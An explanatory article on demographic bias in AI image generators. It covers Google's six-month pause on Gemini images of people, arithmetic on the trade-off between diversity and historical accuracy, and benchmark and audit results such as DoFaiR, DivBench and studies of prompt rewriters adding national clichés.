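When CNN asked for comment, Meta referred to a blog post from the previous September, which called bias in generative AI "a new area of research" and said that user feedback would help. NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* reported that by 10 April the tool could draw such a couple but still failed with some wordings of the prompt.

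In *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) used pictures from that spring, Gemini's Black George Washington and Imagine's Asian colonial women, to teach readers how historical errors can reveal that a picture is AI-generated.

### Six months without people

Google's pause lasted far longer than the couple of weeks Hassabis had predicted. On 28 August 2024, just over six months after the pause began, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return over the following days with the new Imagen 3 model.

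They returned only as an early version for paying customers, and only in English at first. Other users could make pictures with Imagen 3 but not pictures of people, and Google said it would extend the feature to more users and languages gradually. The announcement also listed several things that Gemini would not depict:

- identifiable individuals in a photorealistic style
- minors
- excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes

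Google credited the return to technical improvements, better evaluation sets, more red-teaming and clear product principles. One principle was that the user should remain "in control of the creative process", which addresses the complaint that Gemini had overridden explicit requests. But Google did not publish results from the new tests or explain what it had done with the tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether the new system recognized historical settings or just diversified less.

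The pause stopped both of the errors that Raghavan described, but only because Gemini no longer drew people at all. By Friedrich and colleagues' scores, a system that draws no people has a recall of zero for every request, because it shows none of the people it should be able to show. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, because there are no pictures of people to judge.

A complete withdrawal treats all groups equally and is visible to users. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a generator that won't draw anyone is merely useless, while one that draws only some groups is unfair. By that standard, Google's pause was better than the selective refusals it replaced, and better than Meta's block on interracial couples. But for half a year, Gemini users couldn't generate an ordinary picture of a teacher or a football team.

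The rule on minors prolonged part of the withdrawal. Google had strong reasons for caution, since image generators can produce sexual pictures of children. But the rule excluded all depictions of minors, so even paying customers could not generate a picture of a classroom of pupils or a family with young children.

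## Why one fixed rule trades one error for the other

Google, Adobe and Meta all released image generators that produced historical scenes with inaccurate demographics. A short calculation with invented numbers shows why a weaker diversity rule is a poor remedy for these errors.

Suppose an image model draws people from group A 90% of the time when the request leaves ethnicity open. Its provider adds a rule that, regardless of context, inserts a group's name into the request with probability q, choosing equally often among four groups that include A. The model always follows the inserted name. When the rule inserts nothing, the model correctly draws group A for every request that requires group A.

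The results are then

A's share of pictures for underspecified requests = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.25q

error on requests that fix group A = 0.75q

In the first formula, the model draws group A at its default rate of 90% when the rule inserts nothing, and a quarter of the time when the rule inserts a word. For a request that specifies group A, the error is 0.75q because three of the four possible words are wrong.

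| q | A's share when the request is underspecified | Wrong pictures when the request fixes A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 60% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |

No value of q reduces both errors. Each percentage point the rule takes off A's share adds about 1.15 points of error on requests that fix A. A provider that raises q after complaints about narrow defaults and lowers it after complaints about false history only moves between rows of this table.

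An intermediate q has no special advantage, because both errors change linearly with q. If the provider weighs one error against the other at a constant rate, the best choice is almost always q = 0, where the rule never applies, or q = 1, where it always applies. An intermediate q makes sense only if the provider considers large errors disproportionately bad.

Even a weak rule produces many embarrassing errors. At q = 0.2, A's share is still 77%, so most users would notice little change in pictures of doctors. But if the system returns four pictures and applies the rule to each one separately, a request that calls for group A has a 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%, chance of returning at least one person from the wrong group.

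### Adding a detector

The provider can do much better by checking the request first. Suppose a detector recognizes 95% of the requests that specify group A and switches the rule off for them. The error rate for requests that specify group A becomes 0.05 × 0.75q. At q = 0.8, it falls from 60% to 3%, which is still 30,000 wrong images per million such requests if each returns one image.

The detector can also make the opposite mistake and switch the rule off for an underspecified request. If it did this 10% of the time, A's share at q = 0.8 would rise only from 38% to about 43%. With these numbers, a provider could reasonably set the detector to switch the rule off in uncertain cases.

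### The same trade in a real model

In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method works out in advance which changes to the network's internal numbers make a person look male or female. For each picture, it then picks a sex at random and pushes the generation in that direction, without adding words to the prompt. They found that a single strength of push "cannot satisfy both goals", because a weak push leaves the model's default in place and a strong one can override a sex that the user has stated.

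They tested several versions on eight occupations, with 1,000 pictures for each request that did not specify a sex and 300 for each that did. The last two columns show error rates calculated from their published averages, assuming that most pictures showed the stated sex in every occupation.

| Version | Average distance from an even split, open requests | Wrong sex when the request said "male" | Wrong sex when the request said "female" |
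|---|---|---|---|
| Push toward a random sex | 16.5 points | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| Also erase existing signs of sex | 9.5 points | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Also skip requests that state a sex | 5.1 points | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Without correction, the average distance from an even split was 40.3 points. Erasing the existing signs of sex brought the open requests closer to an even split but more than doubled the errors on requests for men. Checking the request then removed nearly all of those errors. The test requests stated the sex outright, as in "a photo of a male nurse", which is presumably easier to detect than the sex implied by "pope".

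A fixed correction can also fail even when every request is underspecified, because defaults differ so much between occupations. In the same tests, an earlier method called Fair Diffusion raised women's share of pilots from 15% to 74%, well past an even split, but raised men's share of nurses only from 0.7% to 16%.

### How strict the trade-off is

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, proved a limit on how accurate and how varied a system's answers can be at the same time. Suppose each question has k possible answers, one of them correct, and the system is right in a share a of cases. The answers are most varied if the wrong ones are spread equally over the other k − 1 options. The highest possible evenness is therefore

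g(a) = −[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k

Evenness here is entropy, a standard measure of spread, scaled so that 0 means every answer is the same and 1 means all the options are equally common. With four groups, a system that guesses at random is right 25% of the time and can reach an evenness of 1. The highest possible evenness falls to about 0.90 at 50% accuracy, about 0.31 at 90%, and 0 at 100%.

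This limit applies to accuracy and variety on the same questions. There it is nearly true by definition, because if only one answer is correct, any variety must come from wrong answers. It doesn't imply that a system that draws popes accurately must draw farmers with little variety. Huang and colleagues used separate sets of questions for the two goals, asking for facts in one and for fair treatment of individuals in the other.

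Real systems can also be far from the limit, which leaves them room to improve on both accuracy and fairness. On race, the image model FLUX 1.1 Pro scored 23.5 out of 100 for factual accuracy, where random guessing would score 25, and only 30.4 for fairness. The low accuracy is not surprising, because the factual prompts were strange requests for an image generator, such as a portrait of a person representing the highest unemployment rate.

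In *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025) measured both demographic variety and how well pictures matched the request. For most of the default settings they tested, some other setting did at least as well on both measures and better on one.

### DoFaiR: diversity instructions and historical accuracy

Wan and colleagues built their 2024 benchmark, DoFaiR, to measure how much historical accuracy a diversity instruction costs. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are a record of that period. They constructed the benchmark in four steps:

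1. GPT-4o proposed famous events for many combinations of period, region and majority group, from 1700 to 2024, and named kinds of people who took part in each.
2. Software searched Wikipedia for evidence of the participants' race or sex.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and recorded which groups were present and which was the largest.
4. The researchers removed entries without evidence and balanced the regions, which left 600 entries on race and 156 on sex.

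Two volunteers checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The race entries list an average of 2.3 groups as present, so an accurate image often includes people of more than one race.

For each entry, Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for the faces of representative participants in the event. They then repeated the request with one of two diversity instructions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other added that anyone could have the role "irrespective of their skin color or races".

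The FairFace classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups. A picture earned credit for each group it correctly included or left out. The table gives DALL·E 3's results on race. The last column converts a published percentage into the average number of groups by which a picture exceeded the historical record.

| Request | Groups correctly included or left out | Surplus groups per picture |
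|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| "Irrespective of" race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "Diverse racial groups" plus retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of" race plus retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both instructions lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by more than eight points, or roughly half a group per picture. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other, perhaps because it followed the instructions less closely.

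The loss for DALL·E 3 may understate the full effect of diversifying. Wan and colleagues used OpenAI's API, where GPT-4 rewrote every request, possibly following a separate diversity rule. If so, even the pictures in the first row already reflected one correction.

The instructions increased the number of racial groups in 55% of cases, and accuracy fell in 64% of those. In the rest, the added variety did not measurably reduce accuracy, and it sometimes corrected a picture that had been too uniform.

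According to the paper's much more dramatic headline figure, diversity instructions increased the departure from real levels of diversity by 182%. That figure averages DALL·E 3's results for race and sex, and most of the increase comes from the results for sex. One row of those results is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to the last decimal place, which suggests a copying error. For race alone, the increase was about 57%.

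### Giving the rewriter the facts

Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy that keeps the diversity instruction but adds historical information. Software retrieves Wikipedia passages about the people in the event, and a language model uses those passages to write an instruction about who should appear. DALL·E 3 receives this instruction along with the original request.

With the retrieved facts, DALL·E 3 was more accurate than it had been with no diversity instruction. Telling a language model to "think step by step" helped less. The model sometimes wrote that only men had taken part in an event and then, because of the diversity instruction, planned a picture that included women.

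The retrieval result is probably optimistic. The remedy searched Wikipedia with the same method used to produce the benchmark's answers, so it had access to much of the evidence behind them. The result shows that DALL·E 3 could use correct facts when given them, but a commercial system would also have to find the facts for requests that nobody had researched in advance. The remedy also depends on the image model. Wan and colleagues tested it only on DALL·E 3 because Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced distorted pictures when given the longer prompts.

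DoFaiR also can't show whether the remedy would preserve variety in pictures of doctors or farmers, because all its requests concern historical events.

### DivBench: testing both kinds of request

DivBench, which Friedrich and colleagues published in 2025, tests for both errors. Its 20 open entries include "farmer" and "professor", and its 40 fixed ones include "nun" and "samurai". The researchers checked the fixed attributes against sources such as Wikipedia and the database Wikidata, where a search for "King of France" returns only men. They generated 100 pictures per entry with each of nine models and used LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about images, to classify the people in them.

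DivBench combines precision, which falls with over-diversification, and recall, which falls with under-diversification, in a third score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that draws only male farmers and a model that draws popes of both sexes each get an F1 of 2/3 for sex, so the two failures count equally under F1. The public response to Gemini suggests that many people would not consider them equally bad.

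Eight of the nine models had high precision, meaning they rarely changed an attribute that the request specified. Their recall varied but was often low, because they drew too narrow a range of people when a request left attributes open. The eight were DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 3, two versions of FLUX and four versions of Stable Diffusion.

Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the highest recall but lower precision than the others. This fits the Black Vikings and the altered "old white man" that Albergotti had reported the year before. Firefly also had the highest F1. In the worked example's terms, it behaved like a system with a large q, while the other models behaved like systems with a small q.

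### Rewriting that takes account of context

Friedrich and colleagues then tried to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5 in three ways. The first, a version of Fair Diffusion, steered each picture toward a randomly chosen sex and race, whatever the request. The other two first asked a language model, Llama 3, to complete a sentence about each entry with the possible sexes and ethnic origins of such a person.

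Llama 3 completed the sentence several times, and a majority vote decided which attributes were possible. The vote should allow only male for "pope" but both sexes for "farmer". One method then steered the image only toward the possible attributes, while the other added suitable attributes to the prompt.

The context-blind version increased variety but lowered precision, as expected from the arithmetic. Rewriting the request with Llama 3's attributes achieved the best precision, recall and F1 of all the methods, including unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Firefly. Context-aware steering came second on precision and had much higher recall than the unmodified model.

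This is the strongest evidence that the trade-off comes from ignoring context and can be avoided without giving up variety. The same step that instructed the system to vary the demographics of farmers also helped it depict popes accurately. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that models did better when a word such as "firewoman" stated the attribute than when they had to infer it from a word such as "pope". A rewriter can infer the attribute and state it in the prompt.

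Park and colleagues follow the same principle in FairPro, which writes a new system prompt for each request and varies only the attributes that the user left open. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) makes a similar distinction for text, scoring language models separately on their ability to treat groups differently and on whether they do so only when they should.

### How far to trust the scores

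DivBench is too small to measure a rare failure. A detector that misses one in 20 kinds of fixed-attribute request would be expected to miss two of 40 such entries, but it would have a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of missing none. Generating more pictures of the same 40 subjects would not help, because a detector that handles "pope" correctly once will usually do so again.

The entries are also short labels, while real requests contain much more context. Llama 3 never had to infer that family members are usually related, which DALL·E 3's rewriter failed to infer in the farm story.

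DivBench's formulas count labels rather than pictures, and Friedrich and colleagues don't state how many pictures a label needs before it counts. If one is enough, a model that draws 99 male farmers and one female farmer has perfect recall. High recall on DivBench therefore doesn't prove that the mix is balanced.

Automated classification adds further errors, especially for race. Huang and colleagues compared FairFace with the majority judgment of three people on 100 generated pictures. It had an error rate of 1.9% for sex and 19.6% for race. Other tests give different figures:

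- *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports 90% accuracy for race on a standard set of faces.
- *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports about 96% on generated faces, but it left out the Middle Eastern and Latino categories because classifiers often confuse them with others.
- *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that FairFace often labels Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian.

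DoFaiR uses all seven of FairFace's racial categories, including those most often confused, and its pictures often show several people. If a classifier has a 10% chance of mislabelling each face, it has a 57% chance of mislabelling at least one in a picture of eight people, and a single mistake can add a group that isn't there. Such mistakes may explain some of the surplus groups in DALL·E 3's pictures even without a diversity instruction. The increase after the instruction is better evidence, because the same classifier labelled both sets of pictures.

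These tools can easily detect a rule that gets 60% of fixed-attribute requests wrong, but they could not confirm that a detector had reduced the error to 3%, because the classifier probably mislabels race more often than that.

Neither DoFaiR nor DivBench defines a passing score. They can rank methods, but a high rank doesn't establish that a method is accurate enough for a product with millions of users. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes studies that only state an ideal from those that also set a tolerance and a pass-fail rule, and argues that a claim to have achieved fairness requires all three.

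### When history doesn't settle the answer

Both benchmarks also assume that someone can say which demographic traits a request fixes. DivBench lists "roman legionary" and "suffragette" among the entries that fix race. But Rome recruited soldiers from an empire that included North Africa and Syria, and the British suffragettes included Sophia Duleep Singh, the daughter of an Indian maharaja. A model that drew such people could lose points for a defensible picture.

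The difficulty is greater for ordinary people, whose lives left fewer records. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 benchmark images from requests for a person doing an everyday activity in a particular century or decade. They concluded they couldn't reliably establish the true demographic mix for so many activities, periods and regions, so they used GPT-4o's estimates instead.

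De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić could only partly check GPT-4o's estimates. For education, agriculture and work since the 19th century, the estimates differed from the closest available statistics by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Those statistics didn't cover race, so this check used continents, and no comparable statistics were available for activities such as cooking or religion. They call the estimates a starting point for finding large discrepancies, not a "correct" way to depict the past.

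Even with that caution, some of the discrepancies are striking. The FLUX.1 model drew too many men in cooking and dining scenes from centuries for which GPT-4o's estimates were mostly women, and it drew mostly women in education scenes from the 17th and 18th centuries, for which the estimates were mostly men. The models generally drew too many white people, although some drew unexpectedly many people who weren't white in scenes of farming and religion.

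The researchers had added no diversity instruction to these requests, so the errors probably came from the models' training data. The worked example assumed that a model makes no mistakes about fixed attributes when the rule is off, which was too optimistic. Removing a diversity rule restores the model's default depictions of the past, which may also be wrong.

A request for "a person farming in the 17th century" also doesn't clearly fit either of the example's two categories. The date makes some pictures less likely, but the request doesn't specify the farmer's sex, ethnicity or country. A detector that can only turn a diversity rule on or off can't handle this request well. The system would need to estimate a plausible range of people and sample from it.

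## What current systems draw and what their rewriting adds

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with 4o image generation. It tested whether each system drew a narrow range of people by default and whether it depicted history inaccurately, and published the results in the addendum to its GPT-4o system card.

For the defaults, it used underspecified requests for individuals, such as "a happy person", and for groups, such as three construction workers.

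| Measure | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White people | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Requests that produced more than one sex | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Requests that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
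| Entropy for sex | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

4o did better on every row, but it did not increase every group's share. Black people rose from 0% to 19% of individuals, while the three Asian categories together fell from 7% to 4%, although more than half of the world's people live in Asia. Neither system drew a measurable share of people with very dark skin.

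### Two measures of variety

To illustrate the measures used in the last four rows, suppose a system draws 20 pictures for each of three requests.

| Request | Men | Women | More than one sex? | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a construction worker" | 20 | 0 | No | 0 |
| "a doctor" | 19 | 1 | Yes | 0.29 |
| "a happy person" | 10 | 10 | Yes | 1 |

OpenAI calls a request's outputs "heterogeneous" if 20 pictures include more than one value of an attribute. Here two out of three requests (67%) qualify. The standard is easy to meet, because one woman among 20 doctors is enough. A system that draws women as only 5% of doctors would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of meeting it.

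Entropy, the measure of spread that Huang and colleagues used, also takes the proportions into account. For two sexes, with p as the share of men, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The three requests average 0.43.

Unlike the overall percentages, these measures reflect how men and women were distributed across requests. If 4o had drawn 79% men and 21% women for every request, its entropy would have been about 0.74. The published figure is 0.27, so if OpenAI averaged over requests, as its description suggests, most of the women must have come from a minority of the requests. The other measure supports this, since all 20 pictures showed people of the same sex for 54% of the requests for individuals.

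### Better history at the same time

The second test covered requests that should produce no variety, such as "The founding fathers". People had the expected attributes 92% of the time in DALL·E 3's pictures and 97% of the time in 4o's. OpenAI considered the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer show much improvement. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests, and the test left out groups that were historically diverse, but only within limits, such as Roman soldiers.

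4o improved on both variety and accuracy, which is evidence from a commercial product that reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other. The comparison can't identify what helped, because OpenAI had changed the whole design of the system.

### DALL·E 3's unexplained narrowness

The scores for DALL·E 3 are hard to reconcile with its history. Early testers saw mostly women, not men, and OpenAI then instructed ChatGPT in 2023 to vary the people in the prompts it wrote for the model.

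OpenAI had since removed the diversity clause from ChatGPT, but it didn't report which instructions were in force during the test, when it ran the test, or whether it used ChatGPT or the API. It noted only that a chat model used DALL·E 3 as a tool and sometimes didn't call it.

The choice of route could matter a great deal, because the API's rewriter was still adding ethnicities to prompts two months before OpenAI published its figures. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected rewritten prompts from the API in late January 2025. In one of their randomly chosen examples, the rewriter turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. When the request mentioned China, the words that most distinguished DALL·E 3's rewritten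 prompts included the names of ethnic groups there: Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan.

*BAFIS* (2026), an audit that used requests for people in various occupations, found an equal gender distribution in DALL·E 3's pictures, which also conflicts with OpenAI's account. But white faces predominated in every model it tested, and more so when the requests were in German.

These results can all be true, since they describe different requests sent by different routes. OpenAI did not explain the low scores, and its published figures aren't detailed enough to show the cause.

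### Two companies, opposite defaults

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, compared two newer models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also known as Nano Banana). The audit used four requests that asked for a photorealistic picture of a person without describing the person. Each system drew each request 400 times, for a total of 3,200 pictures, and DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, classified the people in them.

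| Request | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

With GPT Image 1.5, replacing "a human being" with "someone" changed the people depicted from almost entirely male to mostly female, though a user would probably treat these four requests as interchangeable.

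The systems produced similar results on race. DeepFace labelled 96.9% of the people in GPT Image's pictures and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white. It labelled no one in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, and it labelled 38 people in GPT Image's pictures as Black and six as Asian.

The label "white" covers faces with quite different skin colours. Balestri also measured skin colour, after correcting for the lighting, and sorted it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). For the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's faces had type III or IV skin, compared with about 6% of GPT Image's. DeepFace must have labelled many of those Gemini faces white. Makeup may explain some of the difference, since the women often wore blush, which darkens and reddens the measured colour.

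Balestri suggests that Gemini's tendency to draw women may overcorrect an older male default, but the audit didn't test this. It would be strange for a diversity measure to change the default person from male to female while leaving nearly everyone white. A simpler description is that Gemini's default person is a young white woman, as DALL·E 3's was for the early testers. This fits the age of the people Gemini draws, who average 26.5 years old, compared with 31.7 for GPT Image.

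### Why these figures aren't a trend

White people made up 67% of individuals in OpenAI's test of 4o and 96.9% in Balestri's test of GPT Image 1.5. The two tests differ too much to show whether OpenAI's models became much less varied within a year. OpenAI's requests included occupations and moods, while Balestri's described only a human being. OpenAI sorted people into seven racial groups with its own unpublished setup, while Balestri used DeepFace. Balestri also reached the model through Microsoft's Azure service, where the surrounding software may differ from ChatGPT's.

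Measuring a trend across models requires using the same requests and the same classifier for each. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, did this for four generations of Stable Diffusion. They generated 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations with each model, using five phrasings such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". The last column gives the standard deviation of the percentage of men across the five phrasings, averaged over occupations.

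| Model | Men | White people | Variation between phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% | 9.6 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% | 12.0 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 60.7% | 12.0 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% | 13.3 points |

The share of men rose and then fell, the share of white people rose gradually, and the wording of the request came to matter more. The averages also hide opposite changes in different occupations. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 45% of social workers as men, compared with 71–80% in the earlier models, but it drew 98% of pilots as men, compared with 80–88% before.

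The percentages themselves are less reliable than the changes between models. Gupta and Brown found that women made up only about 40% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures for ten occupations historically dominated by women. Luccioni and colleagues had found about 83% for the previous version in the professions with the most women. The two studies used different lists of jobs, but DeepFace may also have mistaken some women for men, and Gupta and Brown checked it by hand on only 50 pictures. Such errors would affect all four models in roughly the same way.

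They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on the five occupations with the strongest stereotypes. It drew 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. This comparison is weak evidence because it rests on 100 pictures and a single prompt wording, and wording alone can change the result by more than ten points.

### One engineer or a team of engineers

In OpenAI's test, people in groups were more varied than people shown alone, especially in sex. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found the same gap in two newer models, GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Both drew a more balanced mix of men and women in teams of software engineers than in single portraits. GPT Image 2's teams showed no significant bias toward men, while Imagen 4's still showed a small one. Most teams also had a mix of skin tones.

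A single picture of a team can show diversity, but variety among portraits of one person is visible only across many of them. Training could produce this gap if raters reward diversity they can see within one picture, though nobody has shown that this happened. Either way, a teacher who asks for "an agile team" will get a different impression of the model than one who asks for "a software engineer debugging a project".

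### Surnames and cities

If a user requests pictures of people from Baltimore, a realistic set would show mostly Black people, because most of the city's residents are Black. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) tests requests like this by comparing the pictures with US census data for cities, surnames and occupations.

The study measures mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For example, if a hypothetical city is 60% Black, 30% white and 10% Asian, and those groups make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the people in a model's pictures, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.4, so 40% of the pictures would have to show someone of another group to match the city. The two best models in the study, FLUX Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, had average distances of 0.310 and 0.312.

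Imagen 4 Fast came closest to the census when few Black people were expected, as with the surname Chen. It drew too few Black people for every request where the census share was above 5%, and the shortfall was largest for surnames and places where the share was above 40%. For "a person from Baltimore" it drew far too many white people. The model evidently made too little use of what the request implied. A diversity rule with equal odds for every group would also get Baltimore wrong, because it would ignore the city.

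The errors for occupations didn't all favour white people. Asian people appeared too often as chief executives and actors and too rarely as nail technicians.

### Who gets the flattering portrait

A system that drew every group in the right proportion could still draw some groups less favourably. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, for people of 14 stated racial, ethnic or national groups. The requests didn't mention looks. Software trained on human ratings then scored the faces for attractiveness.

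For all 27 generators, faces from requests for white people scored higher than faces from requests for Black or Nigerian people on both main scoring models. To check whether the scoring software was biased toward white faces, Alvero and colleagues also scored photographs of real people. On one model, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. On the other, it was 0.38 and 0.74. Bias in the software can't easily explain that increase.

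The scores agreed only moderately with those of 550 human raters, so they are a rough guide to how people would judge a face. The result still matters for corrections that add ethnic words to a request, because the added words may change how appealing the person looks as well as their ethnicity.

### Rewriting a request set in Finland

The audits above examined finished pictures, which can't show whether a detail came from the image model or from the text it received. Rewriting the prompt can add such details. In an example from Park and colleagues, who studied open models, "a cab driver" became a paragraph about an experienced driver with "his weathered face", which specified the driver's sex and suggested an age.

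To study the rewritten text, Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short requests about everyday life, such as "a living room", covering 14 subjects from housing to policing. They sent each request in English with no place named, and again for 31 combinations of place and language, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. Each system received 8,960 requests (280 × 32).

Urman and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. OpenAI let developers choose the language model that rewrote requests for GPT Image, and the researchers chose a small one, gpt-5.4-nano, to save money. Their GPT Image results therefore apply to that pairing and may not match what a ChatGPT user gets.

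Some rewritten prompts add national stereotypes that are almost comic. In a request for an opposition politician in Australia, the rewriting added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree. It had a person doing sports in Egypt run along the Nile with pyramids in the background, and it placed a lawyer in Finland in front of "snow-dusted buildings" with a Finnish flag motif.

### The markedness score

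To measure how much naming a place changes the rewritten prompt, Urman and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding and calculated

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

where e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten request with no place, e₁ is the embedding of the version with a place, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If the two texts mean the same thing, the score is close to 0.

The United States had the lowest average score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, at 0.24 to 0.35, and then Germany. Finland, with requests in Finnish, scored highest, at up to 0.47 for DALL·E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. The United States probably scored lowest because a request that names no place already produces a roughly American scene, so adding "in the United States" changes little.

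A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Morocco should look different from one in Ohio. The scores also mix the effect of place with that of language, because the request without a place was always in English and most of the others weren't. GPT Image's rewriter returned 52.6% of its prompts in languages other than English, and the researchers machine-translated these before comparing them, which may have inflated some scores. But translation can't explain the whole pattern, since requests in German scored lower than those in most other languages.

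### The flattening score

The second score is meant to detect a rewriter that uses the same few clichés whatever the subject. It averages two shares:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Prevalence is the share of the words added for a place that are distinctive, meaning the rewriter adds them often for that place and seldom for others. Spread is the share of the 280 requests to which the rewriter added at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

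Switzerland and Finland scored highest. The German, French and Italian versions for Switzerland all scored above 0.48 in every system, and the Swedish version for Finland reached 0.55 with GPT Image. In these places only 15% to 22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but the ten leading words appeared in 77% to 96% of requests. Snow, chalets and the Alps turned up in requests about politics and advertising as well as holidays. The United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest.

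Urman and colleagues write that flattening requires both high prevalence and high spread, but the formula takes a plain average of the two, so a high value for one can offset a low value for the other. A place with 18% prevalence and 90% spread scores 0.54, while a place with 40% and 60% scores 0.50. Taking the square root of their product instead, which penalizes imbalance, would give 0.40 and 0.49 and reverse the order. Switzerland's rank therefore depends partly on the choice of average. Its spread of 77% to 96% doesn't depend on that choice and is more informative than the rank.

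The words themselves are also easy to judge without a score:

- **Egypt:** pyramid, sphinx, desert, papyrus
- **Mexico:** sombrero, mariachi, cactus, tacos
- **Saudi Arabia:** desert, thobe, palm, abaya
- **United States:** skyscraper, suburban, lawn, baseball

Several of these are clothes, so the pattern affects people as well as scenery. The rewriter turned a request for someone dressed for a party in Morocco into a person in a silk kaftan with gold embroidery. Some Moroccans do dress like that for parties, but if nearly all the pictures show it, the range of people is too narrow, even if they are all recognizably Moroccan. The rewriter, which providers had used to make pictures more varied, causes this under-diversification.

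### Testing the rewriter by removing it

Depending on the system, between 33% and 46% of the distinctive features in the pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. This correlation doesn't prove that the rewriter caused the clichés, because an image model might draw pyramids for any request that mentions Egypt.

Urman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with two open image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2:

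1. They took the requests set in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English, so that language couldn't affect the comparison.
2. Each model drew every request twice, once from the user's original words and once from the version that GPT Image's rewriter had produced, with all other settings the same.
3. A model that can interpret images, Qwen2.5-VL, described each picture in words.
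4. The researchers compared the descriptions of the two sets.

The table gives the share of FLUX.2's pictures whose descriptions contained a particular word.

| Place | Word | Original request | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "union", as in Union Jack | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | "rain" | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | "desert" | 0% | 14.3% |
| India | "kurta" | 7.8% | 16.7% |
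| United States | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |

SDXL followed the same pattern, with "union" rising from 2.2% to 18.2% of its British pictures. Markedness, measured on the descriptions, rose significantly in all four countries with FLUX.2 and in three with SDXL.

India was the exception with SDXL because both image models already drew Indian clichés, such as bindis and curry, from the original prompts. The rewriter added others, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Removing the rewriter would not remove the clichés that the models already drew without it.

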